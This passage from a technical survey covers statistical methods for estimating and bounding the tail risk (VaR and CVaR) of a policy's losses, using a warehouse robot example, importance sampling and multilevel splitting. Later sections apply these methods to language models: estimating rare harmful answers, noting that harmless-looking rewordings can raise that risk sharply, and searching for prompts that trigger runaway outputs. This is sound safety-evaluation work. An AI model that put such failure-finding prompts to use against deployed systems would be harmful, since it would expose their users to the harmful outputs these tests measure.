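Danielsson and Zhou wanted to know how large the errors are with the amounts of data that banks use. They drew samples of 300 to 12,500 independent losses from Student's t distribution, which has a heavy tail, and divided each estimate by the true value. They repeated this 10 million times for every sample size, because they wanted the extreme quantiles of the estimates to three significant digits. They used the tail masses from the Basel rules, 1% for VaR and 2.5% for CVaR. For a tail that falls like $1/x^3$, 99% of the estimates lay in these ranges, as multiples of the true value:

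| Losses in the sample | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.65 to 2.16 | 0.60 to 2.14 |
| 500 | 0.70 to 1.73 | 0.66 to 1.82 |
| 2,500 | 0.84 to 1.23 | 0.82 to 1.31 |
| 12,500 | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.91 to 1.12 |

With 500 losses and a true CVaR of 100, estimates of 66 and 182 would both fall within the interval. The errors are also lopsided, which a standard error doesn't show, so Danielsson and Zhou recommend reporting the interval itself. In their simulations, the estimates needed 12,500 losses, or 50 years of daily data, to behave as large-sample theory predicts.

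Errors in VaR estimates can be skewed even when the losses are normally distributed. Dowd and Cotter simulated 10,000 samples at each of several sample sizes between 250 and 2,000. At a tail mass of 1%, the VaR estimates were noticeably skewed at the sample sizes banks commonly use. Dowd and Cotter advise against textbook confidence intervals, which assume the estimates are normally distributed.

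Basel sets the tail mass at 1% for VaR and 2.5% for CVaR, so 2.5 times as many losses enter the CVaR estimate, which helps its precision. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that, for large samples, CVaR at 2.5% is still less precise than VaR at 1% whenever $a$ is below 6. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, also find that VaR at 1% does better when tails are heavier. In a shorter account of their results, Danielsson and Zhou give wider ranges for CVaR than for VaR, presumably because both measures there have a tail mass of 1%. With about a year of data and a true value of 100, the range is 64 to 216 for VaR and 48 to 272 for CVaR.

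They conclude that VaR is preferable where accuracy matters, although CVaR is harder to manipulate. This is weak advice for a policy with rare disasters. The warehouse robot's VaR at 5% is easy to estimate because it excludes the rare disasters involving the racks.

VaR estimates from small samples are too inaccurate for setting strict limits on a failure rate. In a revised version of their paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) consider 1,000 losses and a tail mass of 1%, so about ten losses should exceed VaR. They show that an estimate at the low end of the 95% range can have a true exceedance probability of 1.62%. An operator who relied on it would see about 60% more failures than expected.

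The revised version also measures errors on daily returns of US stocks from 1926 to 2014. The true risk of a stock is unknown, so the paper uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data and records how much the estimate varies across them. With 300 days of data and a tail mass of 1%, the average 99% range was 0.65 to 1.49 for VaR and 0.63 to 1.28 for CVaR. The narrower range for CVaR seems to contradict the simulations, probably because the bootstrap can't draw a loss worse than the worst one observed and so misses much of the uncertainty about CVaR in a small sample. For example, if no rack has fallen in 100 runs of the warehouse robot, none will fall in any bootstrap sample of those runs.

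### A limit for every estimation method

Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat (2023) prove in *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* that no alternative to the sample CVaR can improve on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate in general. They study systems that move at random from state to state, where the next state depends only on the present one and each step has a cost. A fixed policy and its simulator usually form such a system. The loss is the sum of all future costs, with the cost after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The evaluator may watch the system and restart it at any time.

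For any estimation method and any number of steps $N$, there is a system on which the average error is at least about $1/(8\sqrt{2N})$. To guarantee an average error below $\varepsilon$ on every system, a method needs at least about $1/(128\,\varepsilon^2)$ steps, so reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps. The proof uses a simple system with one state and normally distributed costs.

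The bound rules out a faster rate, but it is the same for the mean, VaR and CVaR and doesn't depend on the tail mass, so it doesn't explain why the tail is harder to estimate than the mean. It also assumes that the evaluator can only watch and restart the system, so it doesn't cover importance sampling, which changes the probabilities in a simulator to make failures more common.

Thoppe and colleagues also show that the ordinary sample CVaR nearly attains this rate if the cost per step is bounded. The evaluator stops each run after $T$ steps, which gives about $N/T$ independent runs, and computes the sample CVaR of their losses. If each step costs at most $k$, stopping early changes the loss by at most $\gamma^T k/(1-\gamma)$. With $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.66 after 500 steps and 0.004 after 1,000.

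The samples in these results are single steps, which can make a test sound larger than it is. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, a million simulated steps make up 1,000 runs, and only ten of those are in the worst 1%.

### Runs that share a scenario or a seed

All the numbers of runs so far assume independence. Evaluators often save work by running a policy many times in the same scenario, such as one warehouse layout. If each scenario is used for $g$ runs, the sample of $n$ runs is worth only about

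$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For CVaR, $\rho$ is the correlation between the excesses over VaR of two runs in the same scenario. It can be high even when ordinary losses are nearly uncorrelated, because a few scenarios may cause most of the severe failures.

Suppose the warehouse robot brings down racks only in layouts with one particular kind of narrow corner. These make up 5% of all layouts, and a rack falls in 20% of runs in them, so the overall probability is still 1%. The correlation $\rho$ is about 0.19. If an evaluator draws 50 layouts at random and runs the robot 20 times in each, the 1,000 runs estimate the overall probability about as precisely as 215 independent runs would. The chance that no rack falls in any of them is about 8%, compared with 0.004% for 1,000 independent runs. More runs in the same layouts would barely reduce that 8%, because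 there is a 7.7% chance that none of the 50 layouts has such a corner. If the evaluator instead drew 1,000 layouts at random and ran the robot once in each, the runs would be independent.

A shared random seed can have an even stronger effect. The seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, and it determines the sequence of random numbers that follows. If the policy and the simulator have no other source of randomness, two runs with the same seed are identical. Ten copies of each of 100 runs give the same sample CVaR as the 100 runs alone, but a standard error calculated as if all 1,000 runs were independent will be about 3.2 times too small. Shared seeds are useful for comparing two policies, because both policies then face the same situations and some of the random variation cancels out in the difference between their results.

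Overlapping runs cause the same problem. An evaluator might cut the log of a continuously operating robot into one-hour runs that start every six minutes, so one fallen rack appears in ten runs. Banks do something similar when they calculate ten-day losses from daily data and start a new ten-day period every day. Danielsson and Zhou prove that for heavy-tailed losses, $H$-day periods that overlap in this way multiply the variance of both the VaR and the CVaR estimate by $H$. A thousand overlapping ten-day losses therefore give about the same precision as 100 independent ones. In their simulations with 500 daily observations and a $1/x^{2.5}$ tail, 99% of the estimates of ten-day VaR lay between 0.50 and 5.31 times the true value.

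## Guaranteed bounds from a finite sample

Someone who has to approve a policy usually wants a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the CVaR is at most 250," which is firmer than an estimate with a standard error. The 250 is an upper confidence bound, computed from the sample by a rule whose result falls below the true CVaR in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples, here 5%. The 95% describes the rule's reliability over repeated samples, not the probability that a particular bound is correct. All the bounds below assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions the policy will face in use.

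### VaR from sorted losses

Suppose a policy's VaR is above some limit $c$, so its loss exceeds $c$ with probability above $\alpha$. The chance that $n$ runs all stay at or below $c$ is then less than $(1-\alpha)^n$. If that number is at most $\delta$ and no run exceeds $c$, the evaluator can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that VaR is at most $c$. This takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

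runs. At 95% confidence, 59 runs suffice for a tail mass of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly $3/\alpha$.

A few losses above the limit are acceptable if the sample is larger. A run reaches or exceeds the true VaR with probability at least $\alpha$, and the $k$-th largest loss can be below VaR only if fewer than $k$ runs do so. The $k$-th largest loss is therefore a valid upper bound whenever a binomial count with $n$ trials and probability $\alpha$ is below $k$ with probability at most $\delta$. The table shows the smallest $n$ for 95% confidence:

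| Losses above the limit | $\alpha$ = 5% | $\alpha$ = 1% | $\alpha$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

An observed loss can serve as an upper bound on VaR. The largest of 59 losses bounds VaR at 5% from above with 95% confidence, and so does the second largest of 93. This guarantee doesn't depend on how large the losses are, so it holds even when the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite.

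A good policy is most likely to fail the smallest test, which requires 59 runs without a failure. The warehouse robot meets a limit of 10 on its 5% VaR, since only 1% of its runs exceed that limit, but it has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a fallen rack. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 runs and one failure allowed, and to 87% with 124 runs and two failures allowed.

The evaluator has to choose among these plans before testing. Someone who starts with 59 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 gets two chances to pass. A policy that exceeds the limit in 5% of runs passes this combined procedure with a probability of about 7.5%.

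*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a closed-form VaR interval that also requires no knowledge of the distribution, but it is much wider than the two-sided binomial interval. With 10,000 runs and a tail mass of 5%, its 95% interval extends from the sample VaR at a tail mass of 7.7% to the sample VaR at 2.3%. The binomial interval extends from the sample VaR at about 5.4% to the sample VaR at about 4.6%.

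Where VaR jumps, more runs may not bring the bound closer to the true value. Suppose 10,000 runs of the warehouse robot match its true frequencies, with 100 fallen racks and 500 damaged parcels. The upper bound on VaR at 5% is correctly 10. At 1%, the bound is about the 84th largest loss, or 1,000, although the true VaR is 10. The true share of runs that bring down a rack is exactly 1%, and no sample can rule out a slightly higher share, which would make the VaR 1,000. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a quantity that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but a valid upper bound stays at 2 for any number of samples.

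### No such rule for CVaR

Suppose someone proposes a rule that turns $n$ losses into an upper bound $L$ on CVaR, valid with 95% confidence for every possible distribution. Take any policy whose losses are never negative and add one very rare outcome, so that each run has a small probability $q$ of costing $M$ instead of its usual loss. With probability at least $1 - nq$ the outcome stays out of all $n$ runs, and the sample is then the same as it would have been for the original policy. But the CVaR of the changed policy is at least $qM/\alpha$ if $q$ is at most $\alpha$. The rule must reach this value in 95% of samples from the changed policy, so for the original policy

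$$P\!\left(L \ge \frac{qM}{\alpha}\right) \ge 0.95 - nq.$$

This holds for every $M$, so $L$ must be infinite with probability at least $0.95 - nq$. Since $q$ can be arbitrarily small, the rule must return an infinite bound in at least 95% of samples, even for a policy that never causes a loss.

For example, the one-in-a-million fire from an earlier section has a 99% chance of not occurring in 10,000 runs of the warehouse robot, but if it costs 1 billion, it raises the CVaR at 5% from 208 to about 20,200.

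The argument goes back to a 1956 result about the mean by Bahadur and Savage. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) use it in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* to show that the mean of a non-negative quantity has no useful upper confidence bound without further restrictions. CVaR has no such bound either, because it is at least as large as the mean, so any upper bound on CVaR would also be an upper bound on the mean.

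Lower bounds are still possible if losses are never negative. A test can therefore prove that a policy's CVaR is too high, but it can't prove that the CVaR is low enough unless the evaluator assumes something about the largest losses. Budde and colleagues get finite CVaR intervals for quantities with no known maximum because they average the smallest values of a non-negative reward, and those worst outcomes can't fall below zero.

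### Assumptions about the tail

The evaluator can assume that the probability of large losses falls at some minimum rate. Kolla and colleagues derive CVaR bounds for losses whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal or an exponential distribution. These bounds limit the probability that the sample CVaR is too high by a given amount, but a safety claim needs a limit on the probability that it is too low, because an underestimate could lead the evaluator to approve a dangerous policy.

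Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, cover both directions. For continuous losses with a light tail, meaning one that falls at least exponentially, the probability of an error above $e$ is at most

$$6\exp\!\left(-\frac{c\,n\,\alpha^2 e^2}{2(\sigma^2 + \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha^2)}\right)$$

as long as $e$ is not too large. Here $\sigma$ describes the tail and $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution.

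For heavy tails they assume a known limit $u$ on the mean of $C^p$, for some power $p$ above 1 and at most 2. Their estimator leaves out any loss in run $i$ that is larger than

$$\left(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This cutoff grows with $i$, so a single very large loss early in the test can't dominate the result. For the warehouse robot, the mean of $C^2$ is 10,005, so we can set $p = 2$ and $u = 10{,}005$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the cutoff is about 58 after the first run and reaches 1,000 at run 300. The estimator therefore discards the loss from any rack that falls in the first 299 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs with $p = 2$, as usual, and eight times as many with $p = 1.5$.

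These results describe how the error shrinks, but they don't give an evaluator a number $L$. The constant $c$ depends on the unknown distribution, including the density of losses near VaR. The evaluator can't verify $u$ from the sample either, because a loss can be rare enough to be missing from the sample and still raise the mean of $C^2$.

A known $u$ is a strong assumption because it bounds CVaR before any testing. The average of $C^2$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is at most $u/\alpha$, and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so CVaR is at most $\sqrt{u/\alpha}$. For the warehouse robot, this bound is $\sqrt{10{,}005/0.05}$, or about 447.

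### A known maximum loss

A maximum loss $b$ is easier to justify. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, the step limit fixes $b$ at 1,000. In a warehouse, someone has to argue that no outcome can be worse than a fallen rack. The largest loss in the sample can't serve as $b$, because a future run could have a larger one.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, turn $b$ into a bound in two stages. They first draw a band around the observed distribution of losses, using an inequality named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW). With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of a loss above $x$ is higher than the observed share by at most

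$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every $x$ at once. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 1.22 percentage points.

They then look for the worst distribution inside the band. It takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the mildest runs and moves it to the maximum loss. The resulting bound, in the compact form used by *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), is

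$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon\,b + (\alpha - \varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}}{\alpha}.$$

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same shift to bound the mean performance of learned policies.

For the warehouse robot with $b = 1{,}000$ and the 10,000 runs from before, the tail of 5% now consists of 1.22% at the maximum loss, the 1% of racks that fell in the test and 2.78% damaged parcels. The bound is

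$$\frac{0.0122 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.0278 \times 10}{0.05} \approx 450,$$

more than twice the true value of 208. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, the maximum loss fills the whole tail and the bound is simply $b$. At a tail mass of 5% this happens with fewer than 600 runs. At 1%, the test needs about 15,000 runs before it improves on $b$, and at 0.1% it needs 1.5 million.

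An older bound comes from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. If losses lie between $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}},$$

which gives about 410 for the same sample. Brown's theorem requires a continuous loss, and the robot's takes only three values. An evaluator can get around this by adding a random amount between 0 and 0.01 to each loss, which makes it continuous and changes CVaR by at most 0.01.

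Both safety margins grow in proportion to the range of losses and shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. As the tail mass $\alpha$ shrinks, Thomas and Learned-Miller's margin grows as $1/\alpha$, while Brown's grows only as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. At 95% confidence, and with $b$ far above VaR, Brown's margin is smaller for tail masses below about 7%.

Thomas and Learned-Miller originally wrote that their upper bound does not depend on the maximum loss, which would have contradicted the impossibility result. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* to say that the upper bound does not depend on the minimum loss.

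A third method is tighter here and needs only the binomial distribution. By the minimum formula for CVaR, any fixed threshold $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)^+\big] \le t + \frac{(b-t)\,P(C>t)}{\alpha}.$$

If the only possible losses are 0, 10 and 1,000, the obvious threshold is 10. In the sample, 100 of 10,000 runs exceed it, so a binomial bound puts the true probability of exceeding it at no more than 1.18%, with 95% confidence. The bound on CVaR is $10 + 990 \times 0.0118/0.05$, or about 244. It also holds if losses can take other values up to 1,000, provided the evaluator chose the threshold before seeing the sample.

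| Bound on the robot's CVaR at 5%, from 10,000 runs | Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | maximum loss of 1,000 | 450 |
| Brown | continuous loss between 0 and 1,000 | 410 |
| Binomial, threshold of 10 | maximum loss of 1,000, threshold fixed in advance | 244 |
| True value | | 208 |

If the samples again match the true frequencies, bringing the bound within 10% of the true value takes about 1.4 million runs with Thomas and Learned-Miller's formula, 950,000 with Brown's and 27,000 with the binomial one.

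Losses above the threshold often vary in size, and treating them all as $b$ then makes the bound looser than necessary. The evaluator can instead put an upper bound on the mean excess $\mathbb{E}[(C-t)^+]$ with any standard method for bounded quantities. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists several methods and the range, variance or tail condition each requires. One of them, Maurer and Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein bound, also uses the sample variance. For the warehouse robot, it gives a CVaR bound of about 279.

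### Bands that narrow towards the tail

The DKW band is much too wide in the tail because it has the same width everywhere, and that width has to cover the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. With 10,000 runs, an observed share near 50% is typically off by 0.5 percentage points, but the share of fallen racks is typically off by only 0.1.

This becomes expensive when $b$ is high. Suppose the operator can't exclude that a falling rack knocks over others, and sets the maximum loss at 10,000. The same 10,000 runs, none of which cost more than 1,000, now give about 2,650 by Thomas and Learned-Miller's formula and 2,230 by Brown's. The binomial bound with a threshold of 10 is 2,370. But if the evaluator also fixed a second threshold of 1,000 and allowed an error probability of 2.5% for each, the sample limits losses above 10 to 1.22% of runs and losses above 1,000 to 0.037%.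 The CVaR is then at most

$$10 + \frac{990 \times 0.0122 + 9{,}000 \times 0.00037}{0.05} \approx 317.$$

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to all observed losses at once, without having to choose thresholds. For continuous losses, the true probability of a loss no larger than the $i$-th smallest of $n$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $i$ and $n-i+1$, whatever the policy. This distribution is wide in the middle of the sample and narrow at its ends. The paper uses the Berk-Jones statistic to set lower limits on these probabilities that all hold together with 95% confidence. A truncated version ignores losses too low to affect the chosen tail. Any probability left above the largest observed loss is assigned to the maximum possible loss.

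The bounds were tested on classifiers, with each example treated as a run. In one experiment, a network had to name all the objects in photographs from the MS-COCO collection, and a loss between 0 and 1 counted both missed and wrongly named objects. The DKW band guaranteed only that CVaR was at most 1.0, its maximum possible value. The truncated Berk–Jones band gave a bound of 0.419, about twice the actual CVaR of 0.207 on test data. For VaR, the best bound came from a single sorted loss and was 0.166, about a quarter above the actual value of 0.132.

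A band limits the whole distribution, so the evaluator can read off bounds on the mean, VaR and CVaR at several tail masses without dividing the 5% chance of error among them. Each bound is somewhat looser than one made for a single measure. Budde and colleagues built the DKW version into a tool that simulates formal models of systems. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) obtains tighter CVaR bounds than earlier methods, but generally applies only to bounded losses.

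### Applications to language models

Toxicity scores and similar ratings usually have a fixed maximum, so these methods suit language models well. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) chose among candidate prompts for a model by comparing upper bounds on a risk measure instead of average scores. They applied this to open-ended chat, summaries of medical questions and code generation, and extended the bounds to cases where the inputs change after deployment.

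Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit the CVaR of a model's answers without retraining it. An automatic scorer rates each answer, and the system draws new answers until one scores below a threshold. The scorer may disagree with people, so they set the threshold using prompts whose answers have human ratings. For each of these prompts and each possible threshold, the loss is the worst human rating among the answers that score below the threshold. They then choose the highest threshold such that the upper bound on CVaR stays within the target at that threshold and all lower ones.

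Chen and colleagues ran their experiment on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to toxic continuations, with 40 answers to each from the model Llama 2 7B. The toxicity classifier Detoxify rated the answers in place of people, and a version of Detoxify retrained on a skewed selection of comments served as the automatic scorer. They set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest, for tail masses of 50%, 25% and 10%. The CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within the target with the DKW band, the Berk–Jones band and their own bound. Their own bound brought the CVaR closest to the target, so the system had to draw the fewest answers before accepting one.

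The paper's bound is the sample CVaR plus 1.645 standard errors. The introduction describes the guarantee as holding for finite samples, but the theorem holds only in the limit of many prompts. This made no visible difference with 6,000 prompts, but the bound can fail badly when runs are few and disasters are rare. For the warehouse robot, 37% of 100-run tests would include no fallen rack, and the bound would be far too low in all of them, although it is supposed to fail in only 5% of tests.

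*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same weakness with 200 calibration examples. The target was a CVaR of 0.4 at a tail mass of 20%, with 90% confidence, for tumour images, MS-COCO photographs and online comments. The bound by Chen and colleagues kept the CVaR within the target in only about 84% of 1,000 trials. The Berk–Jones bound kept it within the target in every trial but was very cautious. On MS-COCO its CVaR averaged about 0.075, and the system listed 6.8 objects per photograph, about twice as many as with the paper's proposed method.

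That method sorts the calibration losses, which divide the range up to the maximum loss into $n+1$ bins. If losses are continuous, then before either sample is drawn, every way of distributing $m$ future losses over these bins is equally likely, whatever the loss distribution. The method simulates many such distributions, rounds each future loss up to the top of its bin, and takes as its bound the value that CVaR stays below in 90% of simulations. Shi and colleagues state a guarantee for any sample size, and in their CVaR tests the method met the target in 92.5% to 96% of trials. The guarantee applies to the CVaR of the next $m$ losses, not of the underlying distribution.

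### Choosing among several policies

A 95% bound holds for a policy that the evaluator chose without looking at the sample. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a policy 59 times each, and every version exceeds the loss limit in 5% of runs. Each version has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 63%, and the developer will want to present that version.

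Snell and colleagues correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. All 20 bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, so the developer can pick any version, including the one with the lowest bound. The zero-failure test takes 117 runs per version instead of 59. With 1,000 versions it takes 194 per version, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, Thomas and Learned-Miller's CVaR bound for the warehouse robot rises from 450 to about 551.

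Chen and colleagues can search many thresholds without this correction because raising the threshold never lowers the loss. Their procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so it cannot select a higher one that passes by chance. Different prompts or training runs have no such order, so a search over them still needs the correction.

Choosing a policy on one sample and testing it on another often takes fewer runs. The developer with 20 versions can select one by any method and then needs only 59 fresh runs without a failure, while the corrected test takes 2,340 runs in total. The fresh runs must come after the last change to the policy. Training on a sample also selects from far more than 20 policies, so the runs a policy learned from can't be used to certify it.

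## Sampling so that failures appear more often

Most runs of a good policy end without loss and add little information about the tail of its loss distribution. In a simulator, the evaluator can raise the probability of dangerous situations so that they make up most of the test. The raw failure rate is then much too high, but the evaluator can correct for this if they know how the probabilities were changed.

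### Reweighting runs

Importance sampling draws runs from a changed distribution $Q$ instead of the original distribution $P$, and gives each run the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})}.$$

If $Q$ makes some kind of run ten times as frequent, each such run counts a tenth as much. For any function $h$ of the loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(C)] = \sum_{\text{runs}} P\,h(C) = \sum_{\text{runs}} Q\,\frac{P}{Q}\,h(C) = \mathbb{E}_Q[w\,h(C)].$$

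The average of $w\,h(C)$ over runs from $Q$ is therefore an unbiased estimate for any number of runs, as long as $Q$ can produce every run with nonzero $h(C)$ that $P$ can produce.

In an earlier example, the warehouse robot knocked down racks only in the 5% of layouts with a narrow corner, and in 20% of the runs there. Suppose the evaluator now draws such layouts half the time. Runs in these layouts get a weight of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$, and all other runs get a weight of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. A rack falls in 10% of the runs and each fall counts as 0.1, so the estimate still averages 1%. But its variance per run drops from 0.0099 to 0.0009, so the same precision takes about an eleventh as many runs.

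The saving is much larger for rarer failures. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, and the evaluator finds a changed distribution that raises this to 10% and gives every failing run the same weight:

| | Plain sampling | Changed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure per run | 0.01% | 10% |
| Weight of a failing run | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 runs | 0.1 | 100 |
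| Chance of no failure in 1,000 runs | 90% | almost 0 |
| Relative standard error after 1,000 runs | 316% | 9.5% |
| Runs for a relative standard error of 10% | 1 million | 900 |

The ideal distribution would produce only failing runs, in the same relative proportions as under the original distribution. Every weight would then equal the failure probability $p$, so a single run would give $p$ exactly. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call this the zero-variance distribution. Nobody can use it directly, because computing the weights requires knowing $p$. For CVaR, the quantity to estimate is the mean excess over VaR, so the ideal distribution also favours severe failures in proportion to their excess.

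### When a few weights dominate

Sampling from a changed distribution can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate. Suppose the floor is wet in one run out of 5,000, and the robot then fails 10% of the time. On a dry floor it fails in 8 runs out of 100,000. The total failure probability is again 1 in 10,000, but four fifths of the failures happen on dry floors because dry floors are so common.

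An evaluator who suspects that wet floors cause failures simulates them in 98.75% of runs. Each of these runs has a weight of about 0.0002, and each of the few dry-floor runs has a weight of about 80. In 999 out of 1,000 tests with 1,000 runs each, no failure occurs on a dry floor. The estimated failure probability is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 10%. In the remaining test, a single dry-floor failure raises the estimate to about 8%, or 800 times the true value, which makes the average over all tests correct.

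Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for this problem to disappear. For nearly all failing runs drawn from the original distribution, the run's weight divided by $p$ must be small compared with the number of runs $n$. Otherwise a typical failure would change the whole estimate on its own. The condition describes what happens as failures become rarer and tests longer, but it is also a useful guide for a single test. The ratio is 10,000 for plain sampling and 10 for the good distribution in the table. For dry-floor failures in the wet-floor test it is 800,000, so the evaluator would have done much better with plain sampling.

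An earlier rule by Chatterjee and Diaconis sets the required number of runs at roughly the geometric mean of this ratio over the original failures. For the wet-floor test, this gives about 60,000 runs, which is far too few because a dry-floor failure appears only once in a million runs. Beh and colleagues point out that such a gap can arise because an average of logarithms may not reflect the ratios of most failures.

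A common safeguard is to draw half the runs from the original distribution. $Q$ is then at least half of $P$ everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2 and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. Dry-floor failures remain rare, however, and most tests of 1,000 runs would still include none.

### VaR and CVaR from weighted runs

To get VaR and CVaR from weighted runs, the evaluator sorts the losses from largest to smallest and adds up weights instead of counting runs. The tail is full when the weights reach $\alpha n$. The first loss beyond that point is the sample VaR, and the weighted average of the losses within the tail is the sample CVaR. If the last run in the tail has more weight than fits, only the part that fits counts. The minimum formula gives the same CVaR:

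$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_x\left\{x + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(C_i - x)^+\right\}.$$

Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 runs of the warehouse robot, half of them in layouts with a narrow corner, and the results match the true frequencies. The 100 fallen racks have a total weight of 10. If the robot damages parcels equally often in all layouts, there are 25 damaged parcels with a weight of 0.1 and 25 with a weight of 1.9, for a total of 50. At a tail mass of 5%, the tail has room for a weight of 50, so it contains all the racks and 40 of the 50 units of damaged parcels:

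$$\frac{10 \times 1{,}000 + 40 \times 10}{50} = 208.$$

Reaching a standard error of 10% now takes about 820 runs instead of 9,000. However, the VaR estimate becomes slightly less reliable because it depends mostly on damaged parcels in ordinary layouts, which now appear about half as often and each count nearly twice as much.

The weights rarely add up to exactly $n$, so the estimated probabilities may not sum to 1. Dividing by the total weight instead of $n$ fixes this and often reduces the variance, but it introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

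### Harmful answers from language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to language model answers. These models draw their answers at random, so the same request may produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. The loss is 1 if a second model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise.

Angell and colleagues drew answers from a modified model that fails more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer.

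The first test covered five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain answers would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rare.

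The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. One of these, for a request to the model Phi-4, was about 5 in a trillion, but a harmless-looking rewording raised it to 0.15%. Changes of several orders of magnitude were common across 25 rewordings of each request, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in use. Angell and colleagues therefore combined estimates for many requests with extreme value theory to predict the worst case among new ones. Their method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors by the judge carry over into the estimate.

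### Restarting runs that come close to failure

Multilevel splitting keeps the original distribution and needs only a measure of how close a run has come to failure, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a rack. The evaluator sets a series of levels, each closer to failure than the last. When a run reaches a level, the simulator saves the run's state and later restarts several copies from there with new random numbers. It does not continue runs that stay far from failure.

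The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If there are four levels, the last of which is failure, and each of these probabilities is a tenth, the failure probability is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 3,600 runs per level, or 14,400 in total, if the runs at every level were independent. That is far more than the 900 runs needed with a good changed distribution, but far fewer than the million needed with ordinary sampling. In practice the error is larger because many runs are copied from the same few earlier runs and so aren't independent.

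Splitting works poorly for failures that come without warning. For example, distance to the rack doesn't help find runs in which the gripper suddenly breaks while the robot is far from any rack.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method, subset simulation, to models accessed only through prompts and responses. The two kinds of failure it measures are responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that mostly repeat themselves. A fixed rule based on a small language model turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, and this rule defines a probability for every prompt.

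The procedure starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the worst responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts, using a rule that preserves the prompts' relative probabilities, and accepts a new prompt only if its response is also beyond the current threshold. After 900 such attempts, the worst tenth of the new set defines the next threshold. Three rounds after the first bring the total to 3,700 prompts.

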